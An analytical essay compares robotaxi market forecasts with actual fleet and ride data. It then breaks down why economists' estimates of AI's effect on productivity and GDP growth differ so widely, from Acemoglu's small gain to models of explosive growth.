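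Goldman Sachs has published three robotaxi forecasts in three years. In 2024 it expected a few million robotaxis worldwide by 2030 and a market of more than $25 billion. Its 2025 forecast covered only the United States, while Goldman's *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) covers both the United States and the world. Kunde's *Robotaxis* (2026) reports McKinsey's latest figure as up to $430 billion in 2035, which is close to Goldman's $415 billion, though McKinsey's is the top of a range.

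| Forecaster | Made | For | Region | Automation | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | 2030 | US | Level 4 | Robotaxi fares | $7 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | 2030 | US | Level 4 | Robotaxi fares | $19 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | 2024 | 2030 | World | Level 4 | Robotaxi fares | Over $25 billion |
| Allied Market Research | By 2021 | 2030 | World | "Fully autonomous" | Passengers and goods | $38.6 billion |
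| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | 2035 | World | Levels 3 to 5 | Driving software and other AI revenue | $300 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | 2035 | World | Level 4 | Robotaxi fares | $415 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | 2035 | World | Driverless trucks | Freight charges | $560 billion |
| McKinsey | 2016 | 2030 | World | None needed | Shared rides and data services | $1.5 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | 2035 | World | Advanced autonomy | Vehicles, software and services | $2 trillion |
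| Intel | 2017 | 2050 | World | Level 5 | Rides, freight and other services | $7 trillion |

Goldman's two rows for American robotaxis in 2030 show its forecast rising from $7 billion to $19 billion in about a year. In 2025 the bank equated $7 billion with 8% of American ride-hailing, which implies a total of about $88 billion. If that total has not changed, $19 billion would be 22% of it.

Goldman's $2 trillion and $300 billion figures describe the same industry in the same year. They differ because the larger one covers more, including the full price of self-driving cars and trucks. The bank says much of this is existing spending in a new form, as when a shipper sends freight on a driverless truck instead of an ordinary one. If the $2 trillion also includes fares, it counts each robotaxi twice, since operators pay for their cars out of fares.

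Dividing revenue by fleet size quickly tests whether a forecast is internally consistent. Goldman's 2025 forecast had 35,000 American robotaxis earning $7 billion, or $200,000 each a year. The 2026 forecast has 6 million vehicles worldwide earning $415 billion, or $69,000 each, which is plausible if most of them work in countries with lower fares. In the 2024 forecast, 3 million vehicles sharing $25 billion would earn about $8,300 each, or $23 a day, which would not cover the cost of running a taxi. Either the fleet was too large or the revenue was too small, unless the $25 billion left out most of the fare.

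The truck forecasts moved the other way. Goldman cut its figure for American driverless freight in 2030 from $18 billion to $16 billion. Its estimate of a driverless truck's cost per mile in 2025 rose from $6.15 to $8.56. The 2025 forecast put that cost at $1.89 by 2030, while the 2026 forecast puts it at $2.03 in 2035. The bank may have changed which costs it counts, which would explain part of the difference. If not, the new forecast puts the fall in costs at least five years behind the earlier one, and an 11% cut in revenue looks small.

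### McKinsey's $1.5 trillion

McKinsey forecast $1.5 trillion in recurring revenue in 2030 from shared mobility, such as Uber and car-sharing, and from data services, such as in-car entertainment, up from $30 billion in 2015, according to Autovista24's *Global auto revenue pool to almost double by 2030* (2017). IoT ONE, a website that collects technology statistics, incorrectly describes the $1.5 trillion as the size of the self-driving vehicle market in 2030.

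Driverless taxi rides would count towards the $1.5 trillion, but so would rides with human drivers and music subscriptions in private cars, so the forecast could come true without a single self-driving car. In 2016, McKinsey separately forecast that up to 15% of new cars in 2030 would be fully autonomous once the technical and regulatory problems were solved, but it did not attach a dollar figure to that share.

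McKinsey's *The automotive revolution is speeding up* later put the whole car industry at about $6.6 trillion in 2030, with up to 25% of that, or about $1.65 trillion, coming from shared mobility and connectivity. It again gave no separate figure for driverless cars.

### Intel's "passenger economy"

Intel, which wanted to sell its computer chips for self-driving cars, hired the research firm Strategy Analytics, which published *Accelerating the Future* in June 2017 (Lanctot, 2017). According to the study, Intel engaged the firm "to validate the hypothesis" that an economy built on driverless vehicles was coming and had massive potential. That wording assumes the hypothesis is true, whereas a client who wanted a test would have asked whether it was. This doesn't prove that Intel influenced any of the numbers.

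Lanctot's total for 2050 has three parts, which add up to $6.9 trillion.

| Part | Size | What people buy today instead |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer rides | $3.7 trillion | Private cars, taxis, rental cars, public transport |
| Business transport | $3.0 trillion | Mostly freight on trucks with drivers |
| New services | $0.2 trillion | Partly hotels, restaurants and clinics |

Most of the forecast is spending displaced from existing transport. Lanctot defines the market for rides as spending that shifts away from car ownership, taxis, rental cars and public transport, so households and firms would have spent most of the $3.7 trillion on travel anyway. Long-haul trucking accounts for $2.6 trillion of the business part. Lanctot expected driverless trucks to carry about half of the world's long-haul freight by 2050, and made a top-down estimate of that freight market by assuming that the United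 States has about 35% of it.

Only the $0.2 trillion for new services, 3% of the total, is described as new. Lanctot estimated it partly from average customer spending in existing industries such as dining and travel, so a meal from a restaurant on wheels would add its full price to the passenger economy.

Lanctot also compares the $7 trillion with the combined GDP of Japan and Brazil. Because the $7 trillion is revenue and GDP is value added, the comparison makes the passenger economy look bigger than it would be.

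Lanctot defines the passenger economy as including the time people save by not driving, higher productivity, and lower spending on emergency services and congestion, but the method section counts only revenue from services. Anyone who read only the definition would think the $7 trillion included the value of the saved time. The Fortune article *Driverless Cars Will Be Part of a $7 Trillion Market by 2050* (Morris, 2017) described the total as economic activity "and new efficiencies".

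Lanctot supposes that 300 million workers each drive to work for half an hour a day and concludes that driverless cars could free more than 60 billion hours a year. That total would require 400 working days a year. With 250 working days, it is 37.5 billion hours, worth $375 billion at $10 an hour. Adding this amount would raise the forecast's total by only about 5%, though it is nearly twice the figure for new services.

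The method also leaves out sales of vehicles, equipment and technology, so the total excludes the market for Intel's own chips. Intel still had an indirect interest in the figure, because carmakers and investors who believed it would have more reason to build or fund cars that need those chips.

Lanctot's $7 trillion forecast depends on the assumption that Level 5 vehicles will make up nearly half of all vehicles sold in 2050. Lanctot started from a forecast of vehicle sales, worked out how many vehicles would be in use, and multiplied by estimates of trips and fares. Strategy Analytics had three scenarios for production (standard, accelerated and delayed), but Lanctot published a single revenue total, so readers can't tell how much smaller it would be if production were delayed.

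Lanctot also expects people to give up owning cars, which Goldman Sachs doubts will happen within ten years. Running a private car in the United States costs $0.77 to $1.00 a mile, while ride-hailing costs more than $2. If hardware became cheap enough to bring robotaxi rides down to $1 a mile, people could also afford it in their own cars. The bank's forecast stops in 2035, so it doesn't contradict Lanctot's for 2050, but the same argument applies to later years. If most Level 5 cars are privately owned, few of their trips will be paid rides.

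### How $800 billion became an annual figure, and then $800 million

Lanctot writes that revenue could approach a total of $800 billion over the six years from 2030 to 2035. Intel, the sponsor, turned that total into a one-year figure in its press release, writing that the passenger economy would grow from "US$800 billion in 2035" to $7 trillion by 2050.

Journalists had no reason to doubt the release. IBTimes UK reported growth from $800 billion in 2035, and The Drive's *Here’s Why Intel Thinks Self-Driving Cars Will Be a $7 Trillion Business* reported $800 billion in revenue by 2035. IoT ONE lists the same figure next to the misdescribed McKinsey one. Canadian Underwriter's *Intel predicts autonomous driving will spur new ‘passenger economy’ worth US$7 trillion* (2017) cited the press release but wrote $800 million. The Drive made a similar error elsewhere, reporting a saving of $234 million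 instead of Lanctot's $234 billion.

If revenue grew by 50% each year from 2030 to 2035, a total of $800 billion over those six years would mean about $290 billion in 2035. The three versions imply very different paths to 2050.

| Version | Revenue in 2035 | Growth needed to reach $7 trillion in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Lanctot's total, spread over six years | About $290 billion | 24% a year |
| Intel's press release | $800 billion | 16% a year |
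| Canadian Underwriter | $800 million | 83% a year |

The $7 trillion looks easier to reach in Intel's version than in Lanctot's. In Canadian Underwriter's version it looks absurd, because it would require growth of 83% a year for fifteen years, which no sizable industry has sustained.

### Splitting a 17-fold gap

Intel's forecast of $6.9 trillion is 16.6 times Goldman's forecast of $415 billion for robotaxis in 2035. The four-factor formula is easier to apply if each vehicle counts as an adopter. The possible adopters are then all the world's vehicles, and spending per adopter is the fares each driverless vehicle earns.

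| Factor | Goldman Sachs, 2035 | Intel, 2050 | Intel ÷ Goldman | Share of the gap, in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the world | 1.6 billion | 2 billion | 1.25 | 8% |
| Share that are driverless | 0.375% | 22.5% | 60 | 146% |
| Passenger fares per driverless vehicle | $69,000 | $8,300 | 0.12 | −76% |
| Breadth | 1 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 22% |
| Size | $415 billion | $6.9 trillion | 16.6 | 100% |

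Goldman's fleet of 6 million and both totals are published figures. Intel's breadth is its published total divided by its published $3.7 trillion for consumer rides. The other figures are inferred. The number of vehicles in the world in each year is a round guess. Intel's 22.5% assumes that 120 million vehicles are sold in 2050, that half of them are Level 5, that Level 5 sales rose in a straight line from zero in 2035, and that no vehicle has been scrapped. These assumptions give 450 million driverless vehicles.

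Robotaxis wear out quickly, so 450 million is probably too high. With half as many, the driverless share would account for 121% of the gap and fares per vehicle for −51%, but the order of the factors would stay the same. The two forecasts differ mainly in the number of driverless vehicles, and the vehicles in Intel's forecast earn much less each because many are private cars or trucks.

The fifteen years between the forecasts explain most of this. For 2035 alone, Goldman expects $415 billion from robotaxis and $560 billion from driverless trucks, a total of $975 billion. Lanctot expected at most about $800 billion from a similar set of services for 2030 to 2035 combined. So Goldman is more optimistic about 2035, even though its headline figure is smaller.

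### Predicted dates and what happened

Many early forecasts gave numbers of vehicles instead of dollars, which makes them easier to check. The table lists five from 2014 to 2018. IHS Automotive was a research firm, RethinkX is a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, and Waymo is the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

| Forecaster | Made | Prediction | Position now |
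|---|---|---|---|
| IHS Automotive | 2014 | About 230,000 self-driving cars sold in 2025 | About 7,000 robotaxis in the world in 2025 |
| Lyft | 2016 | Driverless cars give most Lyft rides by 2021 | Under 1% of American ride-hailing in 2025 |
| McKinsey | 2016 | Up to 15% of new cars fully autonomous in 2030 | Goldman's 2024 forecast was 2.5% |
| RethinkX | 2017 | 95% of American passenger miles in driverless fleets by 2030 | Far below 1% |
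| Waymo | 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars within a few years, enough for a million trips a day | About 4,000 cars of all makes |

The sales IHS forecast for 2025 were 33 times the size of the entire fleet that year, so the forecast was too high by a factor of at least 33. In 2017, Lanctot gave the date in Lyft's prediction as 2020, a year earlier than Lyft's co-founder had written. Lanctot also reported that General Motors and Lyft planned to deploy a driverless fleet as early as 2018.

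McKinsey and RethinkX both attached conditions to their forecasts. RethinkX expected the 95% share within ten years of regulators approving driverless vehicles, which it thought would happen around 2021. Several American states now allow driverless taxis, so the condition is partly met. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about 130 million a year, while Americans drive more than 3 trillion. Even if Waymo drove the same distance again in other states, its share would be under 0.01% and would have to grow ten-thousandfold to reach 95% by 2030.

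Waymo's own forecast, announced in 2018, that it would have 20,000 cars is the most useful for measuring delay, because the company knew its technology better than any outsider did. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company had about 4,000 cars in October and wants 8,000 by the end of 2026. If Waymo reaches 20,000 by the end of 2027 as planned, it will be about five years late or more.

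In 2024 Goldman cut its forecast for Level 4 cars in 2030 from 3.5% of new sales to 2.5%, and for Level 3 cars from about 12% to 10%. It said progress had been slower than it forecast in 2022 because of technical limits, regulation and business models.

### Robotaxis in 2026

California is the best place to measure the market because its regulator publishes ride counts. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million Waymo rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier.

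Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size by city, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg's estimates from the start of September of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Hubbard reports 51,000 rides a day, which works out to about 24 for each of California's 2,100 cars. Waymo's 2018 plan implied 50. If the average fare were $20, a car giving 24 rides a day would bring in about $175,000 a year, not far below the $200,000 in Goldman's 2025 forecast.

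Hubbard also found that Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Waymo may have added cars faster than riders, or sent cars to explore new areas. At the third-quarter rate, a car that costs $1 per mile driven costs $1.92 per mile with a rider, close to the cost of ride-hailing with a driver, about $2.

Robotaxi fares have not yet fallen below those of ordinary ride-hailing, as forecasters hoped they would. *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (Carscoops, 2026) reported that rides with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, could cost more than an Uber. *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) reported that since June, Waymo has also invited its most frequent riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix to subscribe for $29.99 a month, which gives them priority matching,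 free cancellations and credits. Priority is worth paying for only when cars are scarce, so some cities probably have too few cars at busy hours and too many at other times.

Meanwhile, Goldman has pushed back the date by which it expects cheap rides to become possible. In 2024 it thought the cost of driving a robotaxi could fall below $1 a mile by 2030. In 2026 it forecast that the cost would fall below $1 a mile in the United States by 2035. The two measures may not include the same costs.

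Many people use robotaxis where they are available. In August, Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* that the data firm YipitData estimated robotaxis' share of ride-hailing spending at 15% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. Goldman had expected robotaxis to take 8% of the national market in 2030. The three cities are a favorable sample, though, because Waymo chose them and has most of its cars there.

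Regulators can abruptly shrink the service. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, which the department called "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

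An earlier pause gives some idea of how many rides Waymo loses without freeways. The company stopped using them in the spring and returned gradually from the end of July. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 13% below April's peak of 330,400, and recovered in September. Other causes, such as summer travel, may have contributed to the drop. Losing about a tenth of its rides matters to Waymo, but it would explain very little of a tenfold gap between forecasts.

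Baidu's Apollo Go, China's largest robotaxi service, drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter of 2026, and Baidu counted 30 cities in its network by October (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*). Those 30 include places such as London where it is still testing, so the count overstates the number of markets. In California alone, Waymo drove about one and a half times Apollo Go's distance.

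### The factor with the largest error

So far the largest errors have been in the share of vehicles that are driverless by a given date. IHS's forecast for 2025 was at least 33 times too high. Judging by Waymo's 2018 plan, the error in rides per car is about twofold. Fares have not fallen as forecasters hoped, but most forecasters expected the big reductions around 2030 or later, so it is too early to judge most of the price forecasts. Many of the gaps between published figures, including the sevenfold gap between Goldman's two totals for the whole industry, come from differences in what is counted, and events can't show which choice was right.

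The forecasts were wrong mostly about supply. In the cities with the most robotaxis, riders already spend about 15% of their ride-hailing money on them, while most other places have no service. Companies took years longer than they expected to make cars that could drive without anyone at the wheel, and then had to get permission and map each new area. A forecaster in 2016 could have been right about what passengers would pay and how many would want a ride, and still have been wrong by a factor of 30 because too few cars were in service.

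Forecasts may now be starting to err on the low side. Goldman's 2025 forecast assumed 35,000 American robotaxis by 2030. If Waymo has 20,000 at the end of 2027, it could reach 35,000 by itself by growing only about 20% a year. But Goldman's newer forecast of a million robotaxis worldwide in 2030 requires the fleet to grow 2.7-fold every year from 2025, and the companies that would have to build them have missed their own target dates before.

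## Forecasts of what AI will add to economic output

Robotaxi forecasters were most wrong about how many driverless cars would be in service by a given year. Economists who forecast AI's effect on the whole economy must similarly guess how much work AI will do and how soon. Their estimates range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to economic growth of 30% a year.

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic output measure the gain in three ways. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it leaves out gains that come only from buying more machines. GDP is total output. All three describe the whole economy, so none is directly comparable with AI companies' revenue.

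### Hulten's theorem

Most of the lower estimates apply a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a technology makes one kind of work cheaper, TFP for the whole economy rises by roughly that work's share of the economy multiplied by the cost saving:

gain in TFP ≈ s × c

Here s is the share of GDP spent on the work, and c is the proportion by which its cost falls. If several kinds of work become cheaper, the total gain is s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + ⋯.

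Suppose firms spend 5% of GDP on bookkeeping and new software cuts that cost by a fifth. The formula gives a gain of 5% × 20%, or 1% of GDP, because the people and equipment the software frees can produce about that much of something else.

The example assumes that the freed bookkeepers find other work of about the same value. The formula works best for small changes. If bookkeeping had already become 90% cheaper and firms still bought the same amount of it, they would be spending only 0.5% of GDP on it, and halving the cost again would add just 0.25%. Enormous progress in a narrow activity can therefore add very little to GDP. The formula covers only cheaper ways of doing existing work, not new products.

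### Acemoglu's 0.7%

In the best-known application to AI, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) multiplied four numbers. His paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024.

| Step | Input | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work tasks, by value, that AI could do or speed up | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of those that firms can profitably automate within ten years | 23% | 4.6% |
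| Labour cost saved on each | 27% | 1.2% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 57% | 0.71% |

The first two rows give the share of the economy affected, and the last two give the cost saving in that share. The result is a TFP gain of 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year.

In *Gen AI*, a Goldman Sachs report, Nathan and Grimberg (2024) interviewed Acemoglu about the inputs. The first, known as task exposure, came from a study of which tasks language models and related software could transform. That study gave no dates, so Acemoglu took the 23% from a separate study of computer vision, the software that recognises images, which estimated that this share of the work such software could do would be worth automating within ten years. Applying the figure to language models was a guess, and since AI prices have been falling fast, it is probably the most outdated input. If firms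 automated every exposed task, the same formula would give 3.1%.

The 27% is an average from two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support. Acemoglu left out a third, in which programmers using an AI assistant saved 56%, because its task was unusually simple. Including it would raise the average to about 37% and the total to just under 1%.

By the time of the interview, Acemoglu had lowered the estimate to 0.66%, and to 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn. These tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person, have no clear measure of success.

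GDP rises by more than TFP, because firms buy more equipment when work becomes more productive. If capital grows in step with output, the GDP gain is the TFP gain divided by labour's share. Dividing 0.53% by 0.57 gives 0.9%, the GDP figure Acemoglu quoted in the interview. Goldman Sachs compared its own estimate with 1.1%, slightly higher than the figure Acemoglu quoted.

### Goldman Sachs' 15%

A year earlier, Goldman Sachs had published a far larger estimate. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) used a US government database of the tasks in more than 900 occupations. They judged that AI could do 13 of the database's 39 kinds of work activity, up to a difficulty of 4 on a 7-point scale, and excluded jobs done mostly outdoors or by physical labour. On that basis, they estimated that AI could automate a quarter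 of American work.

Goldman's economists expected 7% of workers to lose their jobs to AI and mostly find new ones that were only slightly less productive. Another 63% would work alongside AI and produce more. Together, these changes would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years, or roughly 15% in total. The economists noted that the electric motor and the personal computer had each been followed by a boost of about the same size.

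The estimated boost varied about tenfold depending on the difficulty level AI was assumed to reach. At level 4, AI can work out the interest cost of financing a new building. If it could only skim a short article for its main point, which is level 2, the boost would fall to 0.3 points a year. If it could analyse the cost of medical care at every US hospital, which is level 6, the boost would be 2.9 points. AI systems have since moved well beyond level 4 on this kind of analysis, which supports the higher estimates in terms of ability, though adoption could still be slow.

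### Splitting the gap

Goldman's forecast of a 15% gain in GDP is 13.6 times Acemoglu's 1.1%. Comparing Goldman's 15% with Acemoglu's 0.7% gives a 21-fold gap, but the 0.7% is for TFP, while Goldman applied its 15% to both labour productivity and GDP. Taking logarithms, as for the market forecasts, splits the 13.6-fold gap as follows.

| Factor | Acemoglu | Hatzius and colleagues | Ratio | Share of the gap, in logs |
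|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could do | 19.9% | 25% | 1.26 | 9% |
| Share of those that firms automate | 23% | 100% | 4.35 | 56% |
| GDP gain for each 1% of tasks automated | 0.24% | 0.6% | 2.5 | 35% |
| GDP gain | 1.1% | 15% | 13.6 | 100% |

The two forecasts use nearly the same estimate of what AI can do. More than half of the gap between them comes from different estimates of how much of that work firms will hand over to AI.

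The third row combines everything else, including the saving on each task and what displaced workers do next. According to *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*, a news report on Investing.com, the bank attributed over 80% of the gap to two assumptions, the share of tasks automated and the movement of workers into other jobs, including new kinds of work. Goldman's economists said Acemoglu had left out the second. This criticism is only partly fair, because Hulten's theorem already assumes that freed workers find equally valuable work. It omits the chance that they move to more valuable work, or to jobs that did not exist before. Acemoglu told Nathan and Grimberg that such new tasks are "not a law of nature".

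The two estimates also cover different periods. Goldman's ten years begin when about half of businesses have adopted AI, while Acemoglu's began in 2024. Nathan and Grimberg put Goldman's forecast for the next ten calendar years at a 6.1% rise in GDP, compared with Acemoglu's 0.9%. Matching the dates therefore halves the ratio between the forecasts, to 6.8. Acemoglu said the disagreement was more about timing than about what the technology could eventually do.

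Goldman also distinguished AI's potential contribution from its own growth forecast. In Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, the same economists expected AI to raise US growth by only 0.4 points by 2034. Their ordinary forecasts already included some gains from new technology, so adding the full 1.5 points would have counted those gains twice. The underlying trend in productivity was also slowing. The 15% is an estimate of AI's potential, not Goldman's forecast for the next decade.

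### The same formula with other inputs

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 estimates published between 2023 and 2025. Several use Acemoglu's method with different numbers.

The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with inputs chosen from their own reading of the research. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year, nearly ten times his. They also made estimates without task shares, by comparing AI with earlier technologies. AI would add 0.8 points a year to productivity growth if it matched the digital boom of the 1990s in the United States, and 1.3 points if it matched electricity in 1920s Europe.

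Economists at the OECD estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to American TFP growth. They assumed savings of about 30% per task, close to Acemoglu's 27%, but modelled the links between industries. If banking gets cheaper, for example, the industries that use banks gain too. An effect called Baumol's cost disease works the other way. When an industry becomes more productive, its prices fall and people spend a larger part of their income elsewhere, often on services such as nursing that AI barely changes. This shrinks the share s in Hulten's formula as c grows. In 2025 the OECD team extended the work to other large economies and estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it, including the United States and Britain.

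Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same two factors as Acemoglu, the share of the economy affected and the cost saving. It estimates a gain of 1.5% of GDP by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. According to Cunningham, the Penn Wharton team took 40% of GDP as exposed, twice Acemoglu's share, and kept his 23%. The team assumed savings of 25%, rising to 40% over the coming decades, and assumed that 40% to 50% of workers would use AI after ten years. As a rough reconstruction, 40% × 23% × 33% × 50% gives about 1.5%. Acemoglu assumed the 23% would be reached within ten years, whereas Penn Wharton treated it as the eventual level and separately allowed for slow adoption.

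International Monetary Fund economists applied Acemoglu's three main inputs to Europe over five years instead of ten, because they judged that the method cannot capture longer-term change. They expected a total gain of about 1%, or 0.2 percentage points a year. Spreading the same total over five years instead of ten doubles the annual rate.

At the other extreme, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) kept Acemoglu's 19.9% and 57%, dropped the 23%, and replaced the 27% with 175.1%. The 175.1% came from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time per task by a further 8%. Multiplying 19.9% × 175.1% × 57% gives about 20% over ten years, 28 times Acemoglu's figure. On a logarithmic scale, the larger task gain accounts for 56% of the difference and dropping the 23% accounts for the rest.

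The 175.1% is a rise in output per hour, but the formula requires a saving in labour cost, like the 27%, and a saving cannot exceed 100%. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much in an hour needs 64% less time for the same output. Putting 64% into the formula gives 7.2%, which is still ten times Acemoglu's estimate but about a third of the published one.

The 14 estimates are also less independent than they look. Cunningham's list includes a figure of 2.5 points of extra GDP growth a year from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The bank's economists calculated the effects on output and prices of a productivity gain of 1.5 points, which they assumed rather than estimated. They took that assumption from Goldman Sachs and a 2023 article by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, so the bank's figure is not independent support for Goldman's.

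### When AI does most of the work

Hulten's theorem gives a one-off gain, in which output rises to a higher level and then grows at about the old rate. Some economists have asked what would happen if AI could do nearly everything, and their results are very different.

Suppose AI does a fraction *a* of all work at no cost, the people who used to do that work move to the remaining work, and the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. Output can then rise to at most 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) times its old level.

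| Share of work done by AI | Highest possible output, as a multiple of the old level |
|---|---|
| 4.6% | 1.05 |
| 25% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | No limit |

As long as some work needs people, the number of people limits output. If no work needed people, that limit would disappear, and the economy could use its output to build more machines, which would produce more output. Suppose, for illustration, that each dollar of machines produces 60 cents of output a year, owners reinvest 40% of that output, and 6% of machines wear out annually. The economy would then grow by 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.06, or 18% a year. Today the same reinvestment brings diminishing returns, because each new machine has fewer workers to run it.

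Korinek and Donghyun Suh published a fuller version of this argument in 2024, which Cunningham summarises. In their model, tasks differ in how much computing they need, and AI takes over the harder ones as computing power grows. In one scenario, full automation within 20 years raises growth about tenfold, to 18% a year. Wages fall by about 85%, because machines can do anything a worker can and employers won't pay a person more than the machine costs. In another scenario, there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, so some always remain for people and growth never takes off.

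The research group Epoch AI built a larger model, GATE, in which spending on AI computing, automation and growth reinforce each other. With its standard settings, world output is growing by about 30% a year by 2035. In some runs, growth passes 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. This requires the output of the automated tasks to make up for much of what people still do slowly.

Both results are conditional forecasts. Korinek and Suh's 18% assumes that AI will be able to do every task within 20 years, and they also presented a scenario in which it never can. Epoch's team described GATE as a source of "qualitative insights". Ege Erdil, its lead author, said the model gives 30% growth with some reasonable settings, but also said "i don't personally predict" that rate for the United States over the next ten years. Erdil expected such growth to take longer and doubted parts of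 the model's structure.

GATE also assumes that a planner sets world investment at the level that does the most good over people's lifetimes. The planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, more than a fifth of world output. Five of the largest American technology companies together spent $448 billion on all their capital projects that year, about 1.8% of that amount. Investment in the model's first year has therefore already differed from what it projected, because companies and investors don't act like the planner.

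Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu wrote in 2024 that there would be about a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that could broadly replace human labour were developed.

### When AI does research

AI could also raise growth by speeding up research, which Acemoglu's estimate leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this omission the paper's biggest fault. It argues that even a mild shift of research towards computing could double the rate of productivity growth, which would far outweigh all the gains counted in his 0.7%. Acemoglu agrees that AI could change how science works, but expects few if any such changes within ten years.

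In their 2023 article, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek estimated the two effects separately. Cognitive work accounts for about 60% of the economy, so by Hulten's formula, output would rise by 18% over ten years if AI made the people who do that work 30% more productive. They then supposed that faster research would add one percentage point to yearly growth from then on. After 20 years, output would have nearly doubled, compared with a 33% rise in the official projection they used. The second effect is much harder to estimate because experiments on customer support or writing don't measure it.

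Most growth models assume that new ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs ever more researchers. The number of human researchers depends on population, but the number of AI researchers would depend on computing power, which a richer economy can buy more of. Their research would raise output, which would pay for more computing power and therefore more AI researchers. Growth would keep accelerating if this feedback more than offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

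Bottlenecks could slow the loop. If a project has ten steps that each take a tenth of the time, and AI makes nine of them instant, the project goes only ten times faster, however good the AI becomes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites the economist Charles Jones, who argues that the steps AI can't improve will limit the production of ideas. It also describes a newer model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks, provided AI takes over research tasks fast enough. Neither result gives a date or a probability.

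### Checking the units

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, a 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, reports a 25-fold gap between Acemoglu's forecast of 0.71% and Korinek's of 18%. But Acemoglu's figure is a total over ten years, while Korinek's is annual. Spread evenly, Acemoglu's forecast is 0.071% a year, which makes the gap about 250-fold.

The 250-fold gap is between the economy's total growth (18%) and an addition to productivity growth (0.071%). If the economy would have grown by 2% a year anyway, AI adds 16 percentage points a year in Korinek and Suh's scenario. Acemoglu's 1.1% gain in GDP over ten years is about 0.11 points a year, so the gap in added GDP growth is about 145-fold.

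Korinek's article with Baily and Brynjolfsson also gives a figure of 18%, but this is a one-time rise in the level of output spread over ten years, or less than two percentage points a year.

The article's headline figure also confuses a ten-year total with a single year's, much as Intel's release did with a six-year total. At 30% growth, the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts for US output in 2035 would be roughly $300 trillion. The gap is near a quadrillion dollars only when all the years from 2026 to 2035 are added together. The 30% is GATE's figure for the world economy, which AI Frontiers applied to the United States.

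The table shows the main estimates as percentage points added to yearly growth. The last two rows exclude ordinary growth of 2% and 3%.

| Estimate | As published | What it measures | Points added a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.71% over ten years | US TFP | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.5% by 2035 | US productivity and GDP | 0.15 |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year | US TFP | 0.25 to 0.6 |
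| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points a year | TFP | 0.68 |
| Hatzius and colleagues | 1.5 points a year, after wide adoption | US labour productivity | 1.5 |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | About 20% over ten years | US productivity | 1.8 |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% a year | Total growth | About 16 |
| GATE | 30% a year | Total growth, world | About 27 |

The estimates in the first six rows differ 26-fold, though they don't all measure exactly the same thing, since a gain in TFP produces somewhat larger gains in labour productivity and GDP. The estimate jumps from the sixth row to the seventh because the seventh assumes AI does all work, while the sixth assumes it does some work more cheaply.

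### What economists and forecasters expect

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth come from people who chose to write about the subject. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed a wider group for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

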